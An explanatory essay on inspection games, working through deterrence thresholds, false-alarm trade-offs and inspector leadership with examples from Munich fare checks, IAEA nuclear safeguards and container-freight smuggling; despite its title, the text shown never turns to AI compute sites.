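# Inspection games: how random on-site visits deter treaty violations, and what the models imply for AI compute sites

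## How an inspection agreement becomes a game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties with opposed interests. The inspector checks whether the inspectee, which may be a state, company or facility operator, keeps an agreed rule, and the inspectee may gain by breaking it. Mathematicians began building these models for arms control in the early 1960s. Since then, the models have mainly been used in nuclear safeguards, the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Other applications include tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution (von Stengel, 2014).

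The models are useful because inspectors cannot look at everything. In the definition given in *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the inspector has limited resources and so can verify only part of what there is to verify. An inspector with six visits a year and thirty sites has to decide where and when to go and how hard to look. The inspectee knows this and can choose the place and time of a violation accordingly.

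### Why quality control is not enough

A factory that tests its light bulbs also checks only a sample, and statisticians have long known how large that sample must be. But light bulbs do not react to the sampling plan. Bulbs made on Thursday are no more likely to fail if the tester always comes on Monday morning, but a government that learns that inspectors always come in January can start its violation in February.

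Avenhaus and Krieger exclude quality control from the subject because it involves no strategic adversary. They also exclude pure search problems, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine in wartime. The submarine is an adversary but breaks no rule by hiding, whereas a treaty inspector's main aim is that there be no violation to find. Besides choosing the time and place of a violation, the inspectee can manipulate the data that the inspector examines, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) point out in *Inspection games*. A statistical test designed for honest measurement errors then has to handle figures that someone has adjusted to pass it.

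*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) uses game theory to model ticket checks on public transport in Munich, where passengers may board without showing a ticket and inspectors check some of them. To illustrate the model with made-up figures, suppose a ride costs €3, the fine is €60, and each check costs the transport company €1.50.

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the company checks everybody, everybody pays and the checks waste money. If it then stops checking, nobody pays and checks become worthwhile again. To reach a stable outcome, both sides have to choose at random. A *mixed strategy* is a rule for picking among the available actions at random, with fixed probabilities. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

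In the ticket game the equilibrium is easy to work out, because each side must make the other indifferent:

- The company checks each passenger with probability fare ÷ fine, here 3/60, or 5%. A passenger who never buys a ticket then pays €60 on one ride in twenty, which comes to €3 a ride, exactly the fare.
- Passengers pay with probability 1 − (cost of a check ÷ fine), here 1 − 1.50/60, or 97.5%. The remaining 2.5% bring in €1.50 in fines per check, exactly what the check costs.

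Each side's probabilities depend on what is at stake for the other side, so the fare does not affect how many people cheat, and the cost of checking does not affect how often the company should check.

In equilibrium, Munich's ticket inspectors should have broken even, but in 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by the city treasurer that they brought in only about half of what they cost. The frequency of checks was about right, according to Avenhaus. He suspects that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before being checked, and that passengers differ too much in when and how often they travel for one average to fit them all. The formula holds for checks that passengers cannot see coming, and this condition matters just as much for reactor inspections.

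A treaty inspector also has different goals from a transport company, because it has no use for fines. In the arms-control version of the model, Avenhaus ranks compliance as the inspector's best outcome, followed by a detected violation and then an undetected one. An equilibrium in which one state in forty cheats would count as a failure.

### Two kinds of error

So far we have assumed that the inspector recognises every violation it looks at. Real inspections can miss violations or raise false alarms. The *non-detection probability*, β, is the chance that an inspection misses a violation when there is one, so the detection probability is 1−β. The *false alarm probability*, α, is the chance that an inspection signals a violation when there is none. On the tram, an inspector who accepts a forged ticket has missed a violation. Flagging a passenger who has paid for a monthly pass but left it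 at home comes close to a false alarm.

The possible errors depend on what inspectors do. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that when inspectors count items from a random sample, they go wrong only if the falsified item is not in the sample, so β is positive and α is zero. When they measure quantities, every reading carries some noise, and an honest operator's figures can look suspicious. Both errors can then occur, and lowering α towards zero generally raises β towards one.

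This affects the kind of game the theorist has to solve. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Much of the work on timing has this form. It assumes that the inspectee will cheat and analyzes how long the violation lasts before somebody finds it, which the inspectee wants to maximize and the inspector wants to minimize. This form is practical because the best inspection plan depends only on technical quantities, such as the number of visits and β, so nobody has to estimate how much a government values a bomb.

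The game is no longer zero-sum if it includes false alarms, because a false alarm harms both sides. The inspectee's reputation suffers, and the inspector has to clear the matter up. The zero-sum form also fails when the question is whether the inspectee will cheat at all. The model must then include the inspectee's gains and losses, even though Avenhaus and Krieger admit that in many applications analysts can estimate these only roughly or not at all.

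### What the IAEA has to detect, and how fast

In nuclear safeguards, the inspector's aim is set out in the agreement itself. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153, is the model agreement the agency uses as the basis for negotiating with states that have joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons. Paragraph 28 defines the objective as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful activities to explosives or to "purposes unknown", and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

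The agency has put figures on the words "significant" and "timely" so that inspectors can plan a year's visits. A *significant quantity* is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It allows for losses in processing, so it differs from a critical mass. *Conversion time* is the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. The current figures are from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

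| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds of either, such as oxides | as for the metal | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | as for the metal | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |
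| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

The conversion times rest on pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA assumes that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the process on substitute materials and has finished the non-nuclear parts of the device. It does not count the days spent moving the material or assembling the weapon.

The theorists derived the idea of a *critical time*, the period within which the inspector must detect a violation for detection to be useful, from conversion time. In a critical-time game, the inspector wins if it finds the diversion within that period and loses otherwise, even if it is only one day late. Avenhaus and Krieger connect this version with the words "timely detection" in paragraph 28. They connect "early detection" with the other version, in which each day of delay slightly increases the inspector's loss. The treaty text supports both readings,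 which can lead to different inspection plans.

The models' yearly calendar also comes from safeguards practice. At the start and end of a reference period, typically a year, inspectors carry out a *physical inventory verification*, a full stocktaking of the nuclear material at a plant. They compare the material with the books and check whether measurement error could explain any difference. Between stocktakings, they make lighter interim inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger assume that the stocktaking finds any diversion with certainty, which they concede is an idealisation. But the detection may come too late. Without interim inspections, plutonium removed from a store in the second week of the year is not discovered missing until the year ends, long after its conversion time has run out.

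An early case from Iraq shows how the agency used these quantities to decide how often to inspect. *Safeguards and Tamuz*, written in 1981 by Gruemm, the agency's head of safeguards, describes the plan for the Tamuz research reactor near Baghdad, which Israel had bombed that June. When the first fuel arrived in 1980, inspectors counted it and certified about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, roughly half a significant quantity. Diverting all of it would not have yielded a bomb, so the agency settled on two or three inspections a year. It planned to inspect every two weeks once the site held more than one significant quantity of fresh fuel.

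The same episode led Gruemm to write that early detection was only one component of deterrence, and that the main deterrent would be the sanctions a state expected from the UN Security Council afterwards. The IAEA today describes the level of deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", but expects it to rise with the agency's ability to detect violations.

### Three phases of work

Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, divide the history of the field into three phases.

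The first phase of research ran from about 1961 to 1968 and concerned a ban on nuclear tests. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies, and in 1962 Melvin Dresher published what was probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature, about how to ration a fixed number of inspections. A test ban suits game theory well because seismographs record many tremors, some of which might be explosions, and the inspector can visit only a few of their sources. Studies from this period paid less attention to measurement errors.

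The NPT led to a second phase, from 1968 to about 1985, in which such errors became central. Inspectors now had to judge whether nuclear material that a plant's books showed as missing was really gone, so the models had to include the statistics of weighing and sampling. Most of the theory of α and β in inspection games comes from this work.

From 1985, new agreements gave inspectors more to check. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty covered missiles, the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE) covered tanks, artillery and aircraft, and the Chemical Weapons Convention extended to civilian industry. In the same period, Iraq and North Korea showed that even perfectly timed visits to declared plants will find nothing if the prohibited work happens elsewhere. The IAEA's response included the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gave it more information and wider access.

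Practice has not kept up with the theory. Avenhaus and Krieger, who have spent much of their careers on these models, count inspection games among the few serious applications of game theory, but write that inspection games over time have been used less than they deserve outside the NPT system. They say that some of the models give concrete advice, while others treat idealised problems with no real application that they know of.

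### Does the model insult the inspectee?

Analysts in this field have faced complaints from the start that they always suppose a state might cheat, even though it has ratified the agreement. According to Avenhaus, this objection has often come from arms-control officials, administrators and political scientists. The IAEA partly agrees in a booklet on its safeguards, where it remarks that deterrence is relevant in very few cases, if any.

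Gruemm, an official at the agency, replied in *Vérification dans le cadre du système des garanties* (1983) that diversion is a working hypothesis, to which the agency must give a low but non-zero probability wherever it applies safeguards. He compared this to airport security, which has to treat any piece of hand luggage as if it might contain forbidden goods and accuses no passenger by doing so. In 1981 he had said that the airport guards cannot exempt well-dressed gentlemen.

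The comparison with airport screening works as a defence of equal treatment, but it is less help to an inspector with too few visits. An airport screens every bag, while the IAEA has to choose where to go, and visiting one state more than another can again look like suspicion. The agency tries to keep its choice of visits separate from suspicion. When it maps the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material, it considers what is technically possible and does not judge what the state intends.

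Avenhaus gives a different answer. The model is meant to show that compliance can be an equilibrium, meaning that the state would not do better by violating the agreement. To show this, the analyst has to work out what the state would get from a violation. In a model that ruled out cheating, every inspection plan would be equally good, including one with no visits. This seems to be the better of the two replies, but it requires the analyst to assign values to what a government would gain from an undetected violation and lose from a detected one, and inspectors can't measure either at a reactor.

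## Detection probability and the penalty needed to deter

An analyst can work out how large a violator's loss must be relative to its gain to deter a violation, even without being able to measure either. Avenhaus gives the inspectee a payoff of 0 for compliance, +d for an undetected violation and −b for a detected one. Because these payoffs are measured relative to compliance, b includes everything that a caught violator loses compared with a party that never cheated: the sanctions, the damaged reputation and the money wasted on the attempt.

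### The deterrence threshold

With β again as the non-detection probability, violating brings the inspectee on average

−b(1−β) + dβ.

Compliance brings 0. It is the better choice if the average above is negative, which means that

b(1−β) > dβ.

The right-hand side is the same as d − d(1−β). Moving the second term across gives (b+d)(1−β) > d, and dividing by b+d gives

1−β > d/(b+d).

The fraction on the right is the *deterrence threshold*, the detection probability above which a government does better by complying than by violating. Suppose a secret programme is worth 10 units to a government if it goes undetected, and detection would leave the government 40 units worse off than complying. The threshold is then 10/50, or 20%. At a detection probability of 15% the government gains 2.5 units on average by cheating, and at 25% it loses 2.5.

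The same inequality means that, for a fixed detection probability, the penalty b must exceed d × β/(1−β). The last column of the table shows how much the required penalty would fall if the detection probability rose by five percentage points.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | The same with 5 points more detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 9 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 |
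| 50% | 1 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 1/9 (0.11) | 0.05 |

Raising the detection probability reduces the required penalty most when that probability is low. Going from 5% to 10% more than halves the penalty needed, while going from 50% to 55% lowers it by less than a fifth. If a government wants the violation very badly, there may be no penalty 19 times as large as the gain, or even 4 times, and the inspector then needs a detection probability of around one half or higher.

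The table assumes that the inspectee cares only about the average outcome, so a one-in-twenty chance of disaster counts a twentieth as much as certain disaster. A cautious government would need less deterrence than the table suggests, and a reckless one would need more.

The other assumption is that a caught violator keeps none of its gain. If inspectors detect the violation only after the weapon is finished, the state may face sanctions but keep the weapon. Sanctions worth four times the gain then produce a net loss of only three times the gain, and the detection probability needed to deter the state rises from 20% to 25%.

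The penalty can also be the loss of a benefit. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) mentions a proposal to reduce crime by paying people who have no criminal record. Undetected criminals would also receive the payment, so only those who are caught lose it. In the inequality, the payment therefore has the same effect as an equal increase in b. This may be useful where nobody can punish the inspectee directly but a supplier can withhold something it wants.

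### A visit must take place and must find the violation

So far 1−β has stood for the whole chance of detection, as if a visit were certain. In practice the inspector visits only some of the time, and the two probabilities multiply. In the general inspection game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues set out, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating when

(probability of a visit) × (probability that the visit finds the violation) = d/(b+d).

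With a penalty of four times the gain, the probability of a visit multiplied by the probability that the visit finds the violation must exceed 20%. If a visit finds the violation half the time, the probability of a visit must be more than 40%, and if it finds it a quarter of the time, more than 80%. If a visit finds it only 15% of the time, even a guaranteed visit doesn't deter, and the inspector needs better instruments, wider access or a second chance to look.

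The multiplication also requires that a visit is equally likely whether or not there is something to find. The Munich fare dodgers who recognised the ticket inspectors broke this condition. The company may well have checked 5% of all passengers, but a dodger who got off in time had a close to zero probability of being checked.

### What the inspector gains from checking

The threshold determines how often an inspector must visit to deter violations, but the inspector's own payoffs determine whether it will want to visit that often. In the Munich game, for example, the earlier made-up figures (a €3 fare, a €60 fine and checks that cost €1.50 each) give these payoffs per ride:

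| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| **Company checks** | company €1.50, passenger −€3 | company €58.50, passenger −€60 |
| **Company doesn't check** | company €3, passenger −€3 | company €0, passenger €0 |

In equilibrium, the company checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% of passengers dodge the fare. The checking rate is the fare divided by the fine, which equals the deterrence threshold d/(b+d). A dodger who isn't caught is €3 better off than an honest passenger, so d is 3. One who is caught is €57 worse off, so b is 57, and the threshold is 3/60, or 5%. The penalty is 19 times the gain, as in the first row of the table above.

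The company receives just under €2.93 a ride at this point, about 7 cents less than if everybody paid and it never had to check.

If the city doubles the fine to €120, the company needs to check only 2.5% of passengers to keep them indifferent between paying the fare and dodging it. Dodging also halves, to 1.25%, but only because the company keeps the fines. Each dodger it catches now brings in twice as much, so its checks break even with half as many dodgers.

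If the city treasury collected the fines and paid the company a flat €60 for each dodger it caught, doubling the fine would still halve the number of checks. But the company would still break even on its checks only if 2.5% of passengers dodged, so the heavier fine would not reduce dodging.

### Do heavier penalties reduce violations?

According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the political scientist George Tsebelis was the first to apply inspection games to criminal justice, and he concluded in 1989 that changing the size of the penalty changes how often police enforce the law but not how often people commit crimes.

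A small game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues use as their first example reproduces the result. The inspectee gets 2 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for compliance. The inspector gets 1 for catching a violation, −2 if a violation happens when it does not visit, −1 for visiting an inspectee that complies, and 0 if it does not visit and the inspectee complies. A visit always detects a violation.

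- The inspector must visit with a probability of 2/3 to make the inspectee indifferent, since d/(b+d) is 2/3.
- The inspectee must violate with a probability of 1/4 to make the inspector indifferent. At that rate the inspector loses 0.5 on average whether it visits or not.

If the penalty rises from 1 to 4, the required visit probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The violation rate stays at 1/4, because the inspector does not weigh the inspectee's penalty when deciding whether to visit. The heavier penalty at first makes violations less attractive, but the inspector then finds fewer of them and visits less often, which makes violating worthwhile again.

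Tsebelis directed this criticism at a style of policy analysis that treats the chance of being caught as a fixed feature of the environment, like the chance of rain. His argument drew many replies, but Weissing and Ostrom (1991) judged in *Crime and Punishment* that it had "weathered the storm of commentaries".

A year later, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992) published *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, the reply most relevant to inspections. They called the result the "Payoff Irrelevance Proposition" and showed that it fails if the policy-maker moves first. Even when both sides move at once, it holds only if the policy choices are discrete and the change in payoffs is small enough. The small game above can illustrate all three conditions.

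**Who moves first.** Suppose the inspector announces its visit probability and the inspectee knows the inspector will keep to it. A probability just above 2/3 then produces full compliance at the lower penalty, and one just above 1/3 does so at the higher penalty. If the inspector can visit only half the time, only the higher penalty deters violations. The inspector must be able to commit to its announced probability, because once everybody complies it would rather skip the visits. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found that even when the inspector moves first, giving it stronger incentives to enforce the law increases the frequency of violations.

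A large increase in the penalty can reduce violations when the old penalty was too light to deter at any visit rate. Suppose a visit finds the violation only half the time. At a penalty of 1, an inspectee that expects a visit every time still gains 0.5 on average by violating, so it always violates. At a penalty of 4, it would lose 1 on average if a visit were certain, so the mixed equilibrium returns, with a violation rate of one half.

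In the small game, the inspector either visits or stays away, at a constant cost per visit. Real inspectorates choose how much effort to make, and each additional visit may cost more than the last as staff run short. A heavier penalty then lets the inspector get by with less effort, and at that lower level an extra visit costs less. Fewer violations are enough to make the extra visit worthwhile, so the violation rate falls. If the cost of one more visit rises in proportion to the effort already made, halving the effort also halves the violation rate.

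Rasmusen (2025), in *Abstracts of Rasmusen's Published Papers*, summarizes this reply more mildly than its title might suggest, writing only that care is needed not to push Tsebelis's reasoning too far.

The result also depends on the inspector's motives. In the Munich game, a heavier fine reduced dodging because it also raised the company's income. In the arms-control game, Avenhaus leaves out the cost of inspections. An inspector that loses nothing by visiting has no reason to skip visits to a party that complies, at least if there are no false alarms. If the detection probability is above the threshold, the inspectee's only equilibrium strategy is then to comply every time.

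The threshold depends less than Tsebelis's result on how the players reach the equilibrium. Kolokoltsov and colleagues replace the calculating inspectee with a large population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing better. Violators do better than compliers below the same threshold and worse above it, so their number grows or shrinks accordingly. Tsebelis's result also requires the inspector to cut its visits in response to a higher penalty. Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested that prediction in the laboratory in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*.

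For a treaty inspectorate, the objections to Tsebelis's result seem stronger than the result itself, at least in the short run. An agreement and an annual budget determine its visits, so it doesn't cancel next week's inspection because sanctions have become heavier. With the visit rate fixed, a heavier penalty can only make violation less attractive. This is less certain over a decade, because the governments that pay for inspections may see heavy sanctions and years of clean reports as a reason to fund fewer visits. That would be the adjustment Tsebelis described, but governments would make it more slowly.

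### Rare checks with heavy penalties

By contrast, the economist Gary Becker had earlier shown, in Spengler's summary, that combining the maximum penalty with the minimum detection effort gives optimal deterrence. This follows from the threshold, since a 50% chance of detection with a penalty equal to the gain deters exactly as well as a 1% chance with a penalty of 99 times the gain. Detection costs money every year, while a threat costs little until somebody has to carry it out, so the cheapest plan is to threaten a very large penalty and inspect rarely.

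Spengler traces the disagreement between Becker and Tsebelis to their assumptions about how the detection probability is set. Becker's conclusion that higher penalties reduce crime holds if the probability is set outside the model. If it depends on the inspector's own payoffs, as in the two-by-two game, raising the penalty makes the inspector check less and crime doesn't fall.

Becker's plan has other problems that don't depend on game theory. A detection probability of one in a thousand would require a penalty of 999 times the gain, but there is a limit to what a state or company can lose. Heavier penalties also do more harm when imposed by mistake. In a 1995 paper on optimal penalties, Rasmusen gave this as one reason for keeping criminal penalties below the maximum, since courts sometimes punish innocent people.

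Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence also gives a violator no reason to stop at a small one. If an undeclared laboratory and a finished weapon brought the same sanctions, a state that had already built the laboratory would add only a greater chance of being caught by going on to build the weapon.

### Nuclear weapons in shipping containers

Few researchers have put numbers into these formulas for a case as serious as nuclear weapons. Haphuriwat, Bier and Willis (2011) did so in *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, prompted by demands that the United States inspect every arriving container for a smuggled bomb. They concluded that inspecting only some containers could deter terrorists in theory, but that in practice 100% inspection is probably necessary unless the United States can credibly threaten the attacker with very severe retaliation.

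The model works in two steps. The United States announces what share of containers it will inspect and whether it will retaliate, and the smuggler then decides whether to try. Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, list the best estimates that went into it:

- 12 million containers, at $30 per inspection
- $3 trillion in damage from a successful attack, which the model also counts as the smuggler's gain
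- $500 million to $1 billion for the smuggler to acquire and smuggle a weapon
- $2.98 trillion in losses to the smuggler from retaliation after a successful attack
- either nothing or $50 billion in losses from retaliation after a foiled attempt
- a 50–100% chance that inspecting the right container finds the bomb

In the paper's formula for a single weapon, the share of containers to inspect is the deterrence threshold divided by the chance that an inspection finds the weapon. The gain d is the damage minus both the losses from retaliation and the cost of the weapon. The penalty b is the cost of the weapon plus any losses from retaliation after a foiled attempt. A weapon cost of $1 billion gives the following results.

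| Retaliation | Gain d | Penalty b | Share to inspect if inspections always find the bomb | Share if they find it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,999 billion | $1 billion | 99.97% | no share deters |
| After a successful attack only | $19 billion | $1 billion | 95% | no share deters |
| After successful and foiled attempts | $19 billion | $51 billion | 27% | 34% |

Without retaliation, a smuggler who is caught loses only the cost of the weapon. That loss is tiny compared with the gain from a successful attack, so almost any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Retaliation after a successful attack removes more than 99% of the gain, but what remains is still 19 times the penalty for being caught. Partial inspection becomes realistic only when the smuggler also expects to be punished for a failed attempt.

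Haphuriwat and colleagues report that their conclusions are robust to changes in specific parameters. This is plausible for the general finding that partial inspection deters smuggling only if the penalty is heavy, but the percentages are much less stable. The 27% in the last row depends on the small difference between two guesses, $3 trillion in damage and $2.98 trillion in retaliation. If the smuggler expected retaliation to cost $2.9 trillion, less than 3% below the estimate, the United States would have to inspect 66% of containers.

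The smuggler in the model also values an attack at exactly the economic damage it does, a convenient assumption with little evidence behind it. The authors conclude that the diplomatic stance on retaliation matters as much for policy as the percentage of containers inspected, and perhaps more.

Inspecting all 12 million containers at $30 each would cost $360 million, which is small compared with the damage from one bomb. A treaty inspectorate can't inspect everything when each visit takes a team several days, so it depends more heavily on the penalty.

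The original model assumed that the United States would carry out its threats. Shan and Zhuang added a third step in which it decides, after the attempt, whether to retaliate. If the smuggler knows that retaliating after a successful attack would hurt the United States more than breaking its word, the threat has no deterrent effect. In that case, the required inspection level was always 100% in their results for a single weapon and no losses from retaliation after a foiled attempt.

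## False alarms and the announced inspection strategy

A promise to inspect deters violations only if the inspected state believes it. False alarms give the inspector a reason to break that promise, because a false alarm at an honest state could lead to a dispute that hurts both sides.

### What a false alarm costs

Avenhaus adds two losses from false alarms to the arms-control game. The inspector loses e, which might stand for the staff time spent resolving the alarm, and the inspectee loses f, which might stand for halted production or suspicion abroad. He assumes that both are smaller than the losses from a real violation. The inspector loses a from a violation it catches and c from one it misses, with e < a < c, and the inspectee's loss f is smaller than the penalty b.

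If α is the false alarm probability, an inspectee that complies during an inspection now loses fα on average, where before it lost nothing. Complying is still better than violating if

−fα > −b(1−β) + dβ.

The right-hand side equals −b + (b+d)β. Adding b to both sides and dividing by b+d gives

β < (b − fα)/(b+d).

The detection probability 1−β must therefore exceed (d + fα)/(b+d), which is the old deterrence threshold plus fα/(b+d). For the government that gains 10 from an undetected programme and loses 40 from a detected one, the old threshold was 20%. If it loses 4 from a false alarm, the threshold rises to 20.4% at a false alarm probability of 5%, and to 21.6% at 20%. The direct effect on the inspectee is small as long as it loses much less from a false alarm than from a detected violation.

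### Fewer false alarms, more missed violations

The inspector can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, but it then misses more violations. As an illustration, suppose that inspectors compare a plutonium plant's stock with its books once a year. Measurement errors alone make the apparent loss vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4 kg. A diverter takes 8 kg, one significant quantity. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the inspector can choose among these combinations:

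| Alarm if the apparent loss exceeds | False alarm probability (α) | Detection probability (1−β) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 kg | 20% | 88% |
| 5.1 kg | 10% | 76% |
| 6.6 kg | 5% | 64% |
| 9.3 kg | 1% | 37% |
| 12.4 kg | 0.1% | 14% |

Every row uses the same measurements, so a higher detection probability comes with more false alarms. At the extreme, an inspector that always raised an alarm would catch every diverter but also accuse every honest operator. Only better measurements can improve both figures at once. If the standard deviation fell to 2 kg, the inspector could achieve a detection probability of 95% with a false alarm probability of 1%.

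A government with a threshold of about 20% would comply in the 1% row but not in the 0.1% row. A government whose gain equals its penalty has a threshold of about 50%, so the inspector would have to accept a higher false alarm rate, somewhere between 1% and 5%.

A diverter can also choose how to divert, for instance all at once or a little each month. In the standard procedure, as Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise it, the analyst first fixes α and finds the test with the lowest β against the diversion that is hardest for that test to detect. The analyst then returns to the full game to choose the best α.

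### Why compliance is not stable

Suppose the two sides choose at the same time and the inspector announces nothing. The inspector can either inspect, with given values of α and β, or stay away. If the inspectee is certain to comply, the inspector expects to lose eα by inspecting and gains nothing, so it stays away. The inspectee then does better by violating. Full compliance is therefore not an equilibrium, even if an inspection would detect violations with a probability far above the threshold.

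What remains is a mixed equilibrium, in which the inspectee violates with a probability x that leaves the inspector indifferent. An inspection costs eα on average if the inspectee complies. If the inspectee violates, it saves the inspector (c−a)(1−β) on average, because a caught violation is less bad than a missed one. The two effects balance when

(1−x)eα = x(c−a)(1−β).

Dividing both sides by xeα and rearranging gives Avenhaus's formula:

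1/x = 1 + ((c−a)/e) × ((1−β)/α).

Suppose the inspector's gain from catching a violation rather than missing it is ten times its loss from a false alarm, and the detection probability is 90%. If the false-alarm probability α is 5%, then 1/x = 1 + 10 × 0.9/0.05 = 181, so the inspectee violates with a probability of about 0.6%. If α is 20%, 1/x is 46 and the probability is about 2.2%.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If all of them were in this inspectee's position, even these low rates would mean an average of one state violating at the lower false alarm rate and four at the higher one. Most real states presumably have much less to gain from violating, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows why a treaty inspectorate can't be content with the mixed equilibrium.

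As in Tsebelis's result, the inspectee's penalty does not appear in the formula. Travel and staff costs would have the same effect as eα, since the inspector also avoids them by not visiting a compliant party. An inspectorate with perfect instruments therefore still has this problem if it counts the cost of its visits.

### Announcing the strategy

The solution is for the inspector to move first. In *inspector leadership*, the inspector announces its strategy, including any probabilities, and commits to it. In 1934 the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this kind of advantage for firms setting prices, and Michael Maschler applied it to inspections in 1966. Avenhaus and Krieger explain in their 2020 book that the idea suits inspections well because an inspector can openly announce its strategy and keep to it, while an inspectee that plans to cheat can hardly do the same.

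The result is easiest to see in a game where each side has two choices, which is the subject of the first proposition in von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016). The inspector commits to the same visit probability it would use in the mixed equilibrium, and the inspectee responds by always complying.

The government with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40 can again serve as an example. Let a false alarm cost it 4, with α at 5% and a detection probability of 90% per visit. It is indifferent between complying and violating when the visit probability is

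d / ((b+d)(1−β) − fα) = 10/(45 − 0.2), or about 22.3%.

For the inspector, suppose that a false alarm costs 1, a caught violation 5 and a missed one 15.

| | Both sides choose at once | Inspector commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Visit probability | 22.3% | 22.3% |
| Violation probability | 0.55% | 0 |
| Inspector's average loss | 0.083 | 0.011 |
| Inspectee's average loss | 0.045 | 0.045 |

The inspector visits no more often than before, but its average loss falls by more than 85%, and the inspectee is no worse off. In the simultaneous game, some violations had to occur to make visits worthwhile, but an inspector that has committed to visiting no longer needs that incentive.

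At exactly 22.3% the government is indifferent between complying and violating, so the assumption that it complies needs a justification. Maschler postulated that an indifferent inspectee would choose what is better for the inspector. The later argument, which von Stengel credits to Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir (1991), is that if an indifferent government violated, the inspector could raise the probability by a tiny amount and make compliance strictly better. In practice an inspector would want a margin, because it can only guess at the government's gain and penalty.

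The proposition requires the inspector to prefer compliance to violation at the announced visit rate. The small game used earlier to illustrate Tsebelis's result fails this condition. Its inspector earns 1 for catching a violation and loses 1 for visiting a compliant inspectee. At a visit probability of 2/3, it loses 0.67 on average if the inspectee complies and breaks even if the inspectee violates. If this inspector could commit to a visit rate, it would announce one slightly below what deterrence requires, because it does better when the inspectee violates. A body whose budget or standing depends on the number of violations it finds is therefore a poor candidate for leadership, the role of announcing the visit rate.

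Announcing the inspection strategy in advance makes no difference in the zero-sum games common in research on inspection timing, because each side can guarantee its best result even if the other side knows its strategy.

#### Announcing the alarm limit

In another version of the game, Avenhaus has the inspector always inspect and announce its false alarm probability, α. A higher α means a higher detection probability, so the inspectee complies once α is high enough. The inspector therefore picks the lowest α that deters violations, because a higher one would only produce more false alarms.

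In the plutonium example, if a false alarm hurts the inspectee a tenth as much as the penalty would, the inspector should announce an α of about 0.2% when the penalty is four times the gain, 2.3% when the two are equal, and 9% when the penalty is a third of the gain. The right α depends on how strongly the inspectee is tempted, unlike the 1% or 5% that scientists often use by convention.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extended this to inspections in several stages. If neither side cares at which stage an alarm comes, the same equation holds, with α and β now describing the whole series. If twelve monthly tests are independent and each has a 5% false alarm probability, an honest operator has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. To keep the yearly probability at 5%, each test could have a false alarm probability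 of only about 0.4%.

Choosing the alarm limit is not always enough to deter violations. Avenhaus and Krieger's book gives an example with one interim inspection a year in which no value of α deters, because the inspectee gains from every day before detection and even an inspector that always raised the alarm could do so only on the day of its visit. Avenhaus and Krieger add that nobody has yet used the procedure in practice, because it depends so heavily on both sides' payoffs.

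### Binding the inspector

Leadership can fail because the inspector is tempted to skip visits once the inspectee complies. If the inspectee foresees this, the announcement loses its effect and both sides are again playing the simultaneous game.

A treaty can require the inspectorate to make the visits. Avenhaus and Krieger write that the international community agrees on the frequency of the IAEA's interim inspections and provides the budget for them. An inspectorate has little reason to skip a visit if it can't keep the money it saves.

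The draw itself can be open to checking. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides in each period, with a verifiable probability, whether an inspection takes place, and he suggests that a treaty could prescribe an overall frequency and a public randomisation device. If officials spun the wheel in January for the whole year and published the result, the inspectee would know which months had no inspections. They could instead draw in public each morning and, if the draw calls for an inspection, leave for the site at once. Or they could draw in secret and deposit the sealed list of dates with a third party, who opens it at the end of the year. The sealed list lets the inspectee confirm afterwards that nobody changed the dates, but the inspectee must still trust that the original draw was random.

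Without such a check, an inspectee would find it hard to tell whether the inspector was keeping its word. At a visit probability of 22.3% a year, an honest inspector would leave a given site unvisited for five years in a row 28% of the time. Combining the records of many sites would provide much better evidence. Across thirty sites, the same probability would produce six or seven visits a year on average, and a year with none would be strong evidence that the inspector had stopped making the random draws.

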